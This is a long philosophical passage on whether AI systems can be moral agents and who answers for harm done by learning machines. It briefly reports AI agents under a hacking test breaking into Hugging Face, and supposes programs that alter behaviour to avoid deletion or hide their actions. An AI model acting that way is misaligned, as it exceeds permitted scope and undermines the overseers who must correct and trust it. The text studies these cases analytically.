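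In Stahl's example, he pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. He may have been saving her from a reckless skater, doing what she asked, or trying to get her hit by a lorry, or a bird may have startled him. There is no limit to the facts that might be relevant, and no algorithm can determine in advance which ones are. Stahl says humans can pick them out because they take part in the situation and in the social life that gives it meaning.

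For this reason, Stahl expected computers to fail the Moral Turing Test, a version of the Turing test proposed by Colin Allen and colleagues in which the conversation is about morality. He limited this prediction to the computers of his day and conceded that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one. The experiment with GPT-4 that Wong cites suggests that the prediction is no longer reliable.

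Stahl says that if a computer passed, it would take a further debate to decide what that meant for its moral status. He thinks an agent grasps meaning by having a body and emotions, learning, and growing up among others who treat it as an equal. He acknowledges that this is circular, because an agent has to understand moral discussion to join in, and has to join in to understand it. Children gradually learn to do both, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine never could.

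Semler describes understanding as a set of abilities, which she takes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and do both in a similar case. If Leila understands why she shouldn't drag Arthur out of bed by a sore hip, she can see why she shouldn't force a spoon into a sore mouth.

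This list doesn't mention feelings, but it's unclear whether it excludes existing machines. A language model can give several explanations of why forcing the spoon would be wrong, so either it has some moral understanding or its written answers are poor evidence of the abilities on the list. Semler doesn't claim that existing systems possess moral concepts. She suggests that possessing them may require using them more consistently across new cases and distinguishing moral rules from mere conventions.

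Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn against inferring a capacity from a performance. They call seeing a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", much like seeing faces in clouds. They argue that each capacity needs its own evidence, not that every such attribution is mistaken. For moral understanding, that evidence could include whether a program that explains the rule about the spoon also follows it when running the hoist.

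### Organisations and their members

So far the only uncontested moral agents have been human beings, each with a mind of their own. List looks for another example in organisations. He argues that some of them really are intentional agents, and he doesn't treat "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" as shorthand for what its managers intend. Economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, by attributing beliefs and goals to them. As with free will, List treats as real, at least provisionally, whatever our best explanations require.

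List thinks moral agency requires more than intentional agency. But he tentatively defends the view that both artificial systems and companies could, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents. A company has no experiences of its own, so if it can be responsible, it seems a moral agent doesn't need to be conscious.

The obvious objection is that a company relies on the minds of its members. Suppose a hospital committee will approve a drug if it is both safe and affordable, and votes separately on each question.

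| | Is the drug safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the hospital use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carlos | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes |

The committee approves the drug although two of its three members are against it. This pattern is well known in the theory of voting, and it supports List's view, because we can't infer the committee's decision from what most of its members wanted. But each vote came from a person who knew what an unsafe drug does to people. The committee may have reached a conclusion of its own, but its understanding of what is at stake seems to come from its members.

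We can test this by replacing Amir, Beth and Carlos with three programs that vote as they would have. The committee still represents the drug as safe and affordable, still aims to supply such drugs, and still acts accordingly, so nothing relevant to List's definition of intentional agency has changed. Someone who thinks the committee has stopped being a moral agent must think it was one because its members had minds.

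An objector who relies on the consciousness of an organisation's members also faces a problem. Suppose a committee consists of three clerks who count ticks on coded forms without knowing that the forms are about drugs. The clerks are conscious, but none of their thoughts concern patients. An organisation's members must therefore understand what it is deciding, as well as being conscious. In a large company, there may be nobody who understands the whole decision, so the objector would have to say that such a company sometimes acts without being a moral agent.

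Many people could accept that, so the objection survives. Organisations show that an agent's beliefs and aims needn't all belong to one conscious mind, but not that a moral agent can exist with no conscious mind anywhere in it. Semler notices the same gap and doesn't base her argument on groups.

### Agency without intelligence

More recently, Floridi (2023) has argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that successful action doesn't need a mind, and that the makers of language models have separated it from the need to understand or reflect. Syndicate's introduction to a symposium on his work illustrates the idea with a dishwasher. It gets plates as clean as a person would, though by a quite different process, because it works in a closed box built to suit it. Floridi thinks people similarly help AI succeed by adapting the world around it.

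In 2025 Floridi defended the "multiple realisability" of agency, the idea that things can be agents in very different ways, as a sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time. If he is right, people, companies and programs can all be agents even if they work differently inside. But someone could say the same about intelligence, and then programs might be intelligent in their own way. Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on how we define intelligence. Wong makes the more basic complaint that Floridi's 2023 article is among those that simply assume artificial systems can act.

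Even if Floridi is right, he has shown only that an agent can be effective without a mind. Véliz could agree with almost everything he says about language models and draw the opposite conclusion, that such systems are not moral agents because they act without understanding. To get from effective agency to moral agency, Floridi still needs the criterion he proposed with Sanders.

Maud van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, doubts that anyone has separated agency from intelligence. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, she argues that a chatbot doesn't produce meaningful text alone. The user has to choose a prompt, judge the answer and correct it, all of which take understanding. She calls the user and the model together a "collaborative agent", an idea she takes from Sven Nyholm's work on automated cars and weapons. This agent includes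 a thinking human who supervises the model, so it still involves intelligence.

This resembles the objection to List, except that the user supplies the mind, rather than a company's members. It was most convincing for the chatbots of 2023, whose users read each answer as it came. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) describes newer programs that pursue complex tasks over long periods. In tests, Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found serious flaws in widely used software and worked out how to exploit them, almost always with no human guidance after the first prompt.

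Someone still wrote that prompt, but Leila's manager also told her to get Arthur up. If giving an instruction makes a person part of the agent, then Leila and her manager are a collaborative agent too, and few people would conclude from this that Leila isn't an agent herself. Van Lier's argument is stronger when a person checks the work throughout, because the result then depends on that person's understanding at every stage.

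Van Lier's further complaint, that Floridi and Sanders count earthquakes as agents, applies only to their first rough definition, before they add the three criteria. Her stronger point is that meeting those criteria is not enough, because an agent's behaviour must also be "up to" it. Her example is a self-driving laboratory, in which a program forms hypotheses and then designs and runs experiments with a robotic arm. The program does work that previously only a researcher could do, but it often follows a predetermined procedure and is always limited by the equipment. Van Lier leaves open whether this is autonomy or just a high level of automation. The same doubt applies to the hoist, even if it treats its patients well.

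### If some machines are conscious

Suppose researchers found convincing evidence that some machines are conscious. The disagreement about moral agency would shrink, but it wouldn't disappear.

| Whose account | A machine that isn't conscious | A machine that turns out to be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Himma | Not a moral agent | A moral agent if it also chooses freely and knows right from wrong |
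| Véliz | Not a moral agent | A candidate if it feels pleasure and pain, and can govern itself by reasons |
| Stahl | Not a moral agent unless it grasps meaning, which may take emotions | Still has to grasp meaning by sharing in social life |
| Semler | A moral agent if it can act on moral reasons and understand them | The same |
| List | Possibly a responsible moral agent | The same, with a case for stronger moral status |
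| Floridi and Sanders | A moral agent if it meets the three criteria and can cause good or evil | The same |

A conscious machine might experience colours and sounds without finding them pleasant or unpleasant. It wouldn't meet Véliz's requirement that a moral agent feel pleasure and pain, and it probably wouldn't meet Himma's requirement that it be able to feel pride and shame. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, considers a view on which computers are unlikely ever to feel anything and so can't be moral agents in the full sense. Evidence that a computer felt pain would remove that reason for excluding it, though the computer might still have no idea of right and wrong.

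For writers who don't think moral agency requires consciousness, discovering that a machine is conscious would matter more to how we should treat it than to whether it is a moral agent. Semler notes that if moral patients have to be conscious, then a moral agent without consciousness isn't a moral patient. It would be one of the pure agents that Floridi and Sanders set aside. If the hoist were a moral agent and turned out to feel pain, we could wrong it as well as be wronged by it.

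Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the attention to feeling is misplaced even here. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that a machine could have both without feeling anything. They don't believe current systems have either. These capacities also have to last. A program that ran for only a few minutes could be conscious for those minutes, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

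None of this gives a modeller a way to find out whether the hoist is conscious. If two hoists behaved identically and only one of them felt anything, Himma and Véliz might have to judge them differently, but a recording like the one in the hospital case wouldn't show which one did. We could add a variable for consciousness, as Floridi did in 1999, and the model would still be neutral, because the variable doesn't mention humans. But we would enter "yes" for Leila and "unknown" for a machine advanced enough to raise the question. On Himma's account, we could then use the model to show that Leila meets one of the conditions for being a moral agent, but not to determine whether the machine does.

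## Who answers for an agent that others designed

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that an agent is accountable for something good or bad simply by being its source, so they can leave open whether a machine is conscious. To be responsible as well, and so deserve praise or blame, the agent needs the right intentional states.

Suppose Hanna owns a robot mower that learns from experience which obstacles it can push through. It pushes through a hedge and kills her neighbour Samir's tortoise. If the mower meets the three criteria for being an agent, it is accountable for the tortoise's death. Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold it. But Samir wants an explanation and an apology, and the mower can't give him either.

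### Children, dogs and Oedipus

Floridi and Sanders think the only strong objection to calling machines moral agents is the one about responsibility. According to this objection, something is a moral agent only if we could in principle put it on trial. They reply that many moral judgements have nothing to do with trials. Parents tell a three-year-old that it was wrong to bite her brother, years before they would hold her responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog does something good when it finds a lost walker, although it is only playing. In the Greek legend, Oedipus tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both without knowing it. Floridi and Sanders think the story is tragic because he was the source of these evils but not responsible for them.

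The examples show that we can identify the source of something bad without blaming it. They help less in deciding how to think about the mower. Parents correct the girl partly because she will one day be responsible for what she does. Floridi and Sanders add the dog because they anticipate this point.

Oedipus is a weaker example than the dog. Floridi and Sanders distinguish two reasons for not holding an agent responsible: it may be unfair, because the agent lacked information or alternatives, or it may make no sense for that kind of agent. They say that only the second reason matters for machines, but Oedipus has the first kind of excuse, because he didn't know who his parents were. He is clearly capable of responsibility, since he blinds himself when he finds out. He also knew that he was killing a man, so he can be responsible for a killing without being responsible for killing his father.

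That leaves the dog as the best comparison for the mower. We train a dog, reward it and call it good, but if it bites someone, we hold its owner responsible.

### Whether accountability is only causation

In everyday English, being accountable means owing somebody an account of what you did. A minister is accountable to parliament because its members can question her and vote her out. If they could do neither, she could still cause something, as a flood can, but she would not be accountable for it.

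Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes a more precise version of this objection about language models. He argues that a speaker can make a commitment only if she belongs to a practice in which others can challenge what she says and sanction her, and in which she bears the consequences. A language model that writes "I promise" has no position in such a practice, so only people are accountable for its output. In his view, a more capable model would be no closer to having one, because a position in a practice isn't an ability that a test could detect. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

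The legal treatment of companies suggests what that would involve. A court can summon a company, fine it and stop it trading because the law gives it a name, lets it own assets and requires people to reply on its behalf. A legislature could require every robot mower to have its own insurance fund, which could then compensate Samir, but a person would still have to reply to him on the mower's behalf.

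Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense does exclude the flood, because a flood doesn't learn. This matters in practice because anyone investigating the tortoise's death would need to find out what the mower had learned about hedges, and could prevent another death by changing what it had learned. But Floridi and Sanders also say that re-engineering a harmful machine no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river. That makes the difference seem small, because we would then respond to the mower much as we respond to the flood, except that we would adjust the mower itself.

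Identifying the source is still worthwhile. Air accident investigators look for the causes of a crash without assigning blame, so that they can prevent the next one even if nobody was at fault. An inquiry into the mower could do the same. "Source" would be a clearer word than "accountable" for what the inquiry found, because "accountable" suggests that the mower owes Samir an answer.

### Designer, machine and user

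The people who built the mower are much better placed to give him one. In *Computer systems* (2006), the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson argues that we misunderstand machines when we consider them apart from the people who build them. She concludes that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents.

Johnson takes five conditions for action from the traditional account of moral agency:

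- the agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act";
- it does something outwardly, such as moving its body;
- its mental states cause the outward event;
- the outward event has an effect;
- the effect is on a patient, something that others can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet the last four conditions if their internal states stand in for mental states. The mower's stored values make its wheels turn, and the tortoise dies. But she denies that computers have mental states, especially intendings to act. To illustrate intendings, she imagines that John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so Johnson explains the difference by saying that only John formed an intending to act, and that it came from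 his freedom.

This argument is too weak to support her conclusion that machines can never be independent moral agents. She accepts that some learning programs may be non-deterministic, but replies that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. That is only a reason to be unsure about machines. Two copies of a program with the same stored values could also behave differently because of a random draw. She would have to explain why John's case is a choice and theirs is luck, and appealing to a freedom she finds mysterious does little to explain the difference.

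Her positive account doesn't depend on this argument. She says a machine has an intentionality of its own, because its designer set it up to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. A user then sets it going for some purpose. An action with a machine therefore involves a designer, a machine and a user, and we can evaluate all three. Suppose a landmine kills a child many years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded.

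Johnson says the same about programs that learn, because someone programmed how they learn. If the designer and user can't tell exactly what a program will do, they are taking a risk. She therefore considers any level of abstraction that leaves out these people irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents. The camera in Floridi and Sanders's hospital case represents such a level, since it shows two entities treating patients but nobody who designed either of them.

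Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that artificial agents can't be responsible because they are designed. They compare designed agents to manipulated humans. If a surgeon secretly gave a man an irresistible desire to wreck his neighbour's garden, we would blame the surgeon. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

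These theories disagree about why manipulation excuses people. On some theories, it excuses the man because the surgeon bypassed his ability to consider the desire before it became his own. A designed agent could then be responsible if it had enough opportunity to examine and revise the values it started with. On other theories, only the agent's present ability to respond to reasons matters, however it acquired that ability. The mower isn't responsible on either view because it can't consider reasons at all, and that would be true even if it had assembled itself by chance.

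### Tables that a program can rewrite

Learning might still reduce the designer's responsibility, even if the machine doesn't acquire any. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf examine this possibility in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They call the user's view of a program level 1 and the designer's view level 2, although Floridi and Sanders use the same numbers for different levels of abstraction.

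Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf consider agents controlled by tables. In the mower's case, one row might pair "low object ahead, not moving" with "push on". If nothing can modify the table, the designer can read it and see how the mower will respond to any situation. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. At the other extreme, the table is fully modifiable, and the program might rewrite any row. They argue that the designer of such a program would keep strong moral responsibility even if the program met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

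The travel clerk Marek might turn out to follow fixed rules, as the mower does, if we could describe his brain completely, so a fixed table doesn't in itself separate machines from people. They differ in that an engineer wrote the rows of the mower's table and could have written others, whereas nobody wrote the rules in Marek's brain. If the engineer entered "push on" although she knew that tortoises live in gardens, we can blame her for the result.

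This argument from authorship gets weaker as the mower rewrites its table. After two summers, the table may contain none of the engineer's original rows. But she also decided to let the mower rewrite them, set limits on the changes, and decided whether it was ready to use near animals. Those decisions remain hers however much the table changes, and they seem the best reason to say her responsibility stays strong.

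The engineer needn't keep all of the responsibility, though. Suppose Hanna had spent a month teaching the mower to charge at the hedge because it made her children laugh. Much of the responsibility would then be Hanna's, and the engineer might fairly say that Hanna had trained the mower to do something it wasn't designed to do.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines could leave nobody responsible. His argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) is roughly as follows:

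1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. When a machine changes its own rules as it works, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control what it does.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm such machines do, nobody is responsible.

The second premise depends on how precise a prediction has to be. No one could have predicted that the mower would go through Samir's hedge that afternoon, but an engineer could easily have predicted that a mower that learns to push through things would eventually push into something alive. If a man shoots into a wood and hits someone, we don't excuse him on the grounds that he couldn't tell whom he would hit.

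*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* similarly argues that people who release agents for which no human can fairly be called responsible have chosen to trust the learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility to human decision-makers. In Shi and Naumov's terms, these people would be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. The mower's maker might be responsible in this way without being to blame for the tortoise.

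Part of the gap remains. Suppose the maker spent three years testing the mower around small animals and fitted a very reliable sensor, and Hanna followed every instruction, but the sensor fails once and the tortoise dies. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same can happen without a learning machine, as when a gentle, well-trained dog suddenly bites. Many legal systems can make an owner or manufacturer pay for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, so Samir might get compensation even if there is nobody to blame.

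Floridi and Sanders emphasise the more practical difficulty of finding the person to blame. Teams write software to managers' deadlines, using components of uncertain origin, and other people alter the result for years afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise says that computing complicates the already difficult task of attributing responsibility. Floridi and Sanders worry that people who insist on finding a human culprit will assign responsibility at any cost. They think we can stop looking once we accept that the source may be a machine. That is good advice if there is no human culprit, but otherwise it would end the search too early.

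Timaite and Castelle fear that calling products agents will protect their makers in this way. They argue that agency can't be separated from social accountability, and they offer their account in support of licensing models that companies present as agents. Before anyone buys the mower, a licence could settle who has to answer for it.

Nothing in Floridi and Sanders's definition excuses the maker. The mower, the engineer and Hanna can all have contributed to the same death, and naming one of them doesn't rule out the others. Floridi also holds that people who create artificial agents are responsible for what they create. So calling the mower an agent protects its maker only if it leads people to blame the maker less, which psychologists can test.

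### How people blame machines

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how people blame a person, a company and a robot for the same action. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly.

Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. The season was either dry, so that many local people suffered serious health problems, or rainy, so that nobody did. About 43 people read each version.

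Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the partial eta squared for each factor, which is the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explains, excluding the variation that the other factors explain.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Kind of agent | 0.001 | 0.038 |
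| Whether anyone fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Kind of agent combined with outcome | 0.025 | 0.040 |

Participants' blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee in all four combinations of knowledge and outcome except the one where Jarvis didn't know and nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people generally blamed AI agents no more and no less than the others, which seems to understate this difference.

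They do emphasise one exception, which they call the inverse outcome effect: participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference was barely significant by the usual standard when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). The evidence that outcomes affect blame differently for robots than for people and companies is stronger, since the interaction between agent and outcome was highly significant (*p* < 0.001).

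One possible explanation is that participants thought the robot didn't really know anything. To check, Stuart and Kneer asked whether Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, was aware, or merely had information that the groundwater would be polluted. All four phrases appeared on the same screen, so participants could easily have chosen a more cautious one for the robot. They were no more likely to prefer cautious wording for the robot than for the employee. But when Jarvis knew and people fell ill, they credited the robot with less knowledge than the others, and this may have lowered the blame.

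Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when a robot does serious harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. However, they asked only about Jarvis, not about the farming company or whoever built the robot, so the experiment can't show whether the missing blame went to a human. They also warn that if people blame a robot less when it does more harm, a robot that learns from our reactions could learn to prefer situations in which people are at greater risk.

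Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Germany and Japan about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This supports Timaite and Castelle's fear, at least for weapons. But participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI system.

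These results are compatible, partly because one study asked about moral responsibility and the other about causes. Even if both had asked about moral responsibility, people might blame an engineer more than her mower but less than if she had run over the tortoise herself.

### Correcting, isolating and deleting

Stuart and Kneer also suggest that people may blame robots less after serious harm because unplugging one robot doesn't warn the others. This raises the question of what blaming a machine could achieve. Floridi and Sanders propose treating machines in ways that parallel how people treat one another.

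| Censure of people | Censure of machines |
|---|---|
| Mild social disapproval, to change and monitor behaviour | Monitoring and modification |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the infosphere |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without backup |

They note that antivirus software does something similar when it offers to repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. They also suggest that we may need agencies to police artificial agents, as societies once needed police forces and courts for people.

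The first row already shows how different the two columns are. If a teenager mowing Hanna's lawn had killed the tortoise, Samir could have told him how upset he was, and the boy might have taken more care because he understood. A technician can make the mower safer by changing a row in its table, without explaining anything to it. This may work better than disapproval. If the maker has sold 4,000 of these mowers, it can correct them all overnight, including the 3,999 that hadn't harmed anything. It would be unjust to punish 3,999 teenagers for sharing the boy's temperament, but we don't worry about this with mowers, which suggests that modifying them is maintenance and not censure.

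Suppose Hanna instead resets the mower to its factory settings, erasing everything it learned about hedges. If a man lost all memory of a crime, we might wonder whether he still deserved punishment for it. With the mower, we need only ask whether it will do the same thing again. It might, because it started from those settings the first time.

Deletion resembles execution only if no copy survives, and the maker will normally have one. Deleting the agent without a backup can also make things worse for the victim. If Hanna wipes the mower's memory the same evening, Samir may never find out why it went through the hedge, or whether the engineer could have prevented it.

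Some people may want to punish machines anyway. In *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots*, Lima and colleagues (2020) surveyed internet users. Respondents considered AI systems and robots responsible for their actions and deserving of punishment, but didn't think punishing them would achieve the main purposes of punishment.

A more advanced program might change its behaviour to avoid deletion, which would be a kind of deterrence, but it could also learn to hide what it does. For the mower, deterrence has to work through people. Its maker can read about the tortoise and fit a better sensor to avoid the next lawsuit.

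### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them.

In Floridi and Sanders's terms, the agents were accountable for the intrusion because they were its source. How many of them were accountable depends on the level of abstraction. If we observe them individually, each agent that took part was accountable. If we observe the group, as Floridi and Sanders do with companies, it was a single agent that included any members that didn't join the attack.

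The agents were also the first to face correction. OpenAI moved to contain them, which corresponds to isolation on Floridi and Sanders's scale. Calling that a punishment would be odd, since containing them made sense whether or not they deserved it.

OpenAI had to answer for the attack. The company could explain its precautions, apologise and pay compensation, and a court could summon its managers. Investigators can also examine the agents' messages, but as evidence, like a flight recorder after a crash. An agent's message could help explain the attack without being an answer the agent owed Hugging Face.

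Johnson's account fits this case well, and more simply than it fits the mower, because OpenAI was both designer and user and so couldn't blame a careless customer. Matthias might say that OpenAI could not have predicted what its agents would do, and this may be true of the particular target. But OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computers, so it had reason to consider that they might attack the wrong ones. This doesn't settle whether its precautions were reasonable, and only people at OpenAI can be asked to answer that.

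Even so, finding the source was useful, because Hugging Face had to know whose agents had attacked it before it could question the right company. If a customer had been running the same agents, Hugging Face would have had two companies to question.

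## Models that share a frame but record the differences

A tenant called Joan phones her housing company on a Saturday to say that she can smell gas. Nobody acts on the message, and that night her kitchen catches fire. Here are four versions of what went wrong:

- Nora, who answers the company's phone, wrote the message down and forgot about it.
- Nora was out of the room. Her son Theo, who is four, picked up the phone, said "okay" and went back to his toys.
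- Joan reached an answering machine, and the company had never arranged for anyone to listen to it at weekends.
- A program built on a language model took the call, asked sensible questions and filed the report as routine.

Most people would blame Nora and the company but not Theo, and they would disagree about the program. A fully neutral model can separate the four only if it has a variable that distinguishes them. Separate theories of human and machine action would leave us no common terms for comparing the two. Several writers have looked for a middle position, with a common frame that allows for differences. We can ask whether each position settles where responsibility begins and whether it treats like cases alike.

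### Subclasses

Object-oriented modelling already offers a way to share a frame and record the differences. A subclass inherits the features of its class and can add to them or replace some of them. Suppose the class "agent" has a method for acting on a message and another for answering a complaint. A human subclass could add a method for reconsidering an aim after hearing an objection. An artificial subclass could add a record of who made the agent and a method for restoring it from a copy.

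Adding features is harmless, because whatever was true of every agent is still true of Nora and the program. Replacing existing ones is riskier. Nora answers Joan's complaint herself, but a modeller might replace the program's method of answering with one that forwards the complaint to the program's maker. Under a programming rule named after the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, an object of a subclass should do whatever the rest of the system relies on the parent class to do. If the model relies on Joan getting an explanation, forwarding her complaint is fine as long as the maker explains. If the program only sends an acknowledgement, "answering" means one thing for Nora and another for the program, and we have two models with the same name.

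A modeller could satisfy the rule trivially by leaving the parent class almost empty, since any two theories can share a class with no features. So whether this is still one model depends on how much of the moral analysis the parent class contains. If it contains Floridi and Sanders's definition of evil as damage, the four failures are equally bad. If the conditions for blame appear only in the human subclass, humans and machines share a description and a standard for actions, but not conditions of responsibility.

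The labels "human" and "artificial" also mean the model is no longer strictly neutral. We could instead define a subclass by a property, such as the ability to reconsider one's aims, and leave open who belongs to it. That would treat like cases alike, but Theo would be hard to place because he will acquire this ability gradually, and in many programming languages an object can't change class after it is created.

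### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the American philosopher James Moor sorted agents by what they can do. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose behaviour has ethical consequences. His example was the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has safe or honest behaviour built into it, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, can also justify its judgements, and we usually take it to have consciousness, intentional states and free will.

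Joan's call could reach any of these kinds of agent. An answering machine is an ethical-impact agent. A program that forwards every message containing the word "gas" is an implicit ethical agent, because its designer foresaw the danger. A program is an explicit ethical agent if it weighs the risk to Joan against the cost of calling out an engineer and can report how it weighed them. Nora is a full ethical agent.

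Responsibility most naturally begins with full ethical agents, and Moor left open whether a machine could ever be one. But the step to full ethical agency adds several requirements at once. Theo is conscious and has intentions but can't justify a moral judgement, while the program might offer a justification without being conscious. Both fall short of Nora for different reasons, and Moor's ranking of four kinds of agent by sophistication doesn't record that difference.

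### Agency on five dimensions

Dung records such differences by describing agency as a profile on five dimensions, which a system can have to different degrees.

- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, a system keeps seeking certain states despite disturbances, so attributing goals to it helps us predict it. At the high level, it represents how good the possible outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and it uses both to choose.
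- **Autonomy.** At the minimal level, a system can start behaving without anyone setting it off. At the high level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what was built in, and it can develop new goals.
- **Efficacy, or direct impact.** A system has none if it only gives information to a person, who then acts. It has a low level if it acts under supervision or only in a virtual world, and a high level if it acts on the physical world without help.
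- **Planning.** At the minimal level, a system has learned that an outcome can be worth pursuing for what it makes possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher its level.
- **Intentionality.** A system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them.

Goal-directedness comes first, because in his view a system without goals isn't an agent at all. None of the definitions mentions consciousness.

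We can test some of these levels. Psychologists teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unpleasant. If the rat stops pressing at once, it was responding to the value of the outcome, and if it carries on, it was acting out of habit. Similarly, when the program is halfway through booking an engineer, we could tell it that the leak was a false alarm and see whether it stops.

### Profiles of an adult, a child, a company and a program

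The table applies the five dimensions to Joan's case. The levels are illustrative. The program can book engineers and send payments. It keeps notes between calls, and the company's staff monitor its work.

| Dimension | Nora | Theo | The company | The program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High: she stops looking for a plumber once she learns the pipe is fine | High: he drags a chair to the biscuit tin, but not if he knows it is empty | High: it drops a building project when the expected rents fall | At least minimal: it tries a second engineer when the first is busy |
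| Autonomy | High: she starts things unasked and takes up new aims | High: he does too, often to Nora's dismay | High: it enters businesses its founders never considered | Minimal: it checks for messages on a timer, but the company sets its aims |
| Efficacy | High: she can turn off a gas valve | High for things within his reach | High, if its staff are part of it | Low: it makes bookings and payments under supervision |
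| Planning | High: she is saving for a pension | Minimal: he thinks a few minutes ahead | High: it takes out 30-year loans | Moderate: it can work through a long series of steps |
| Intentionality | High: she can ask whether her reason was a good one | Partial: he has beliefs but has barely begun to examine his reasons | High, if its board's reflection counts as its own | Unclear: it gives reasons, but it may not have acted on them |

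Theo's last entry could be too low. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026), a working paper, cites evidence that children in a range of cultures start at age three or four to resist adults' requests that seem harmful or unfair. Resisting such requests takes some judgement, even if Theo couldn't defend that judgement.

The company's efficacy depends on whether we count its staff as part of it. If we do, the company turns off valves all the time. If we treat them as outsiders helping it, the company has no efficacy, because it can't do anything without them.

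The program's entries have changed most since Dung wrote. He gave language models no efficacy because they only produce text, but he made an exception for augmented models, which include the program because it has tools. He also rated video-game programs low on efficacy because their world is only virtual. Payments are digital too, but they affect whether an engineer comes to Joan's flat, so supervision is the better reason for a low entry here. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also acted entirely by digital means, but had effects outside a virtual world.

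The program's intentionality is the hardest to judge. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) says that chatbots can discuss the reasons for their actions afterwards but arguably lack the internal architecture to reflect on those reasons as an adult might. If the program tells Joan that it filed her report as routine because she sounded calm, its engineers would have to check whether her calmness affected how it filed the report.

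We can compare whole profiles in some cases. Let *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> be the levels of *A* and *B* on dimension *i*. By Dung's rule, *A* has more agency than *B* if

*a*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *b*<sub>i</sub> for every *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub> > *b*<sub>i</sub> for at least one *i*

Nora has more agency than Theo because she is ahead on planning and intentionality and level with him on the rest. Theo is ahead of the program on autonomy but behind it on planning, so neither has more agency than the other. This seems better than insisting that one of them must have more agency.

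But we can't tell from the profile where responsibility begins. Dung sets moral agency aside as a special form of agency that involves acting on moral reasons. We could add a rule that only agents with high intentionality are responsible. Nora would then be responsible and Theo wouldn't, the company would be if its board's reflection counts, and the program's status would remain in doubt. That matches most people's judgements, but it makes responsibility depend on one dimension alone. Responsibility can't require a high score on every dimension, though. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, lacks efficacy on Dung's account, but she could be responsible for a cruel message she spelled out.

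The profile does better at treating like cases alike. Dung wants his account to apply to both evolved and built agents, whether they run on neurons or silicon. The one awkward point is autonomy. He says that a system with mostly innate behaviour is still largely under its designer's control. A spider that spins its web by instinct and a robot with a fixed program would both score low on learning, but this reason for the low score fits only the robot, because nobody designed the spider.

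### From degrees of agency to responsibility

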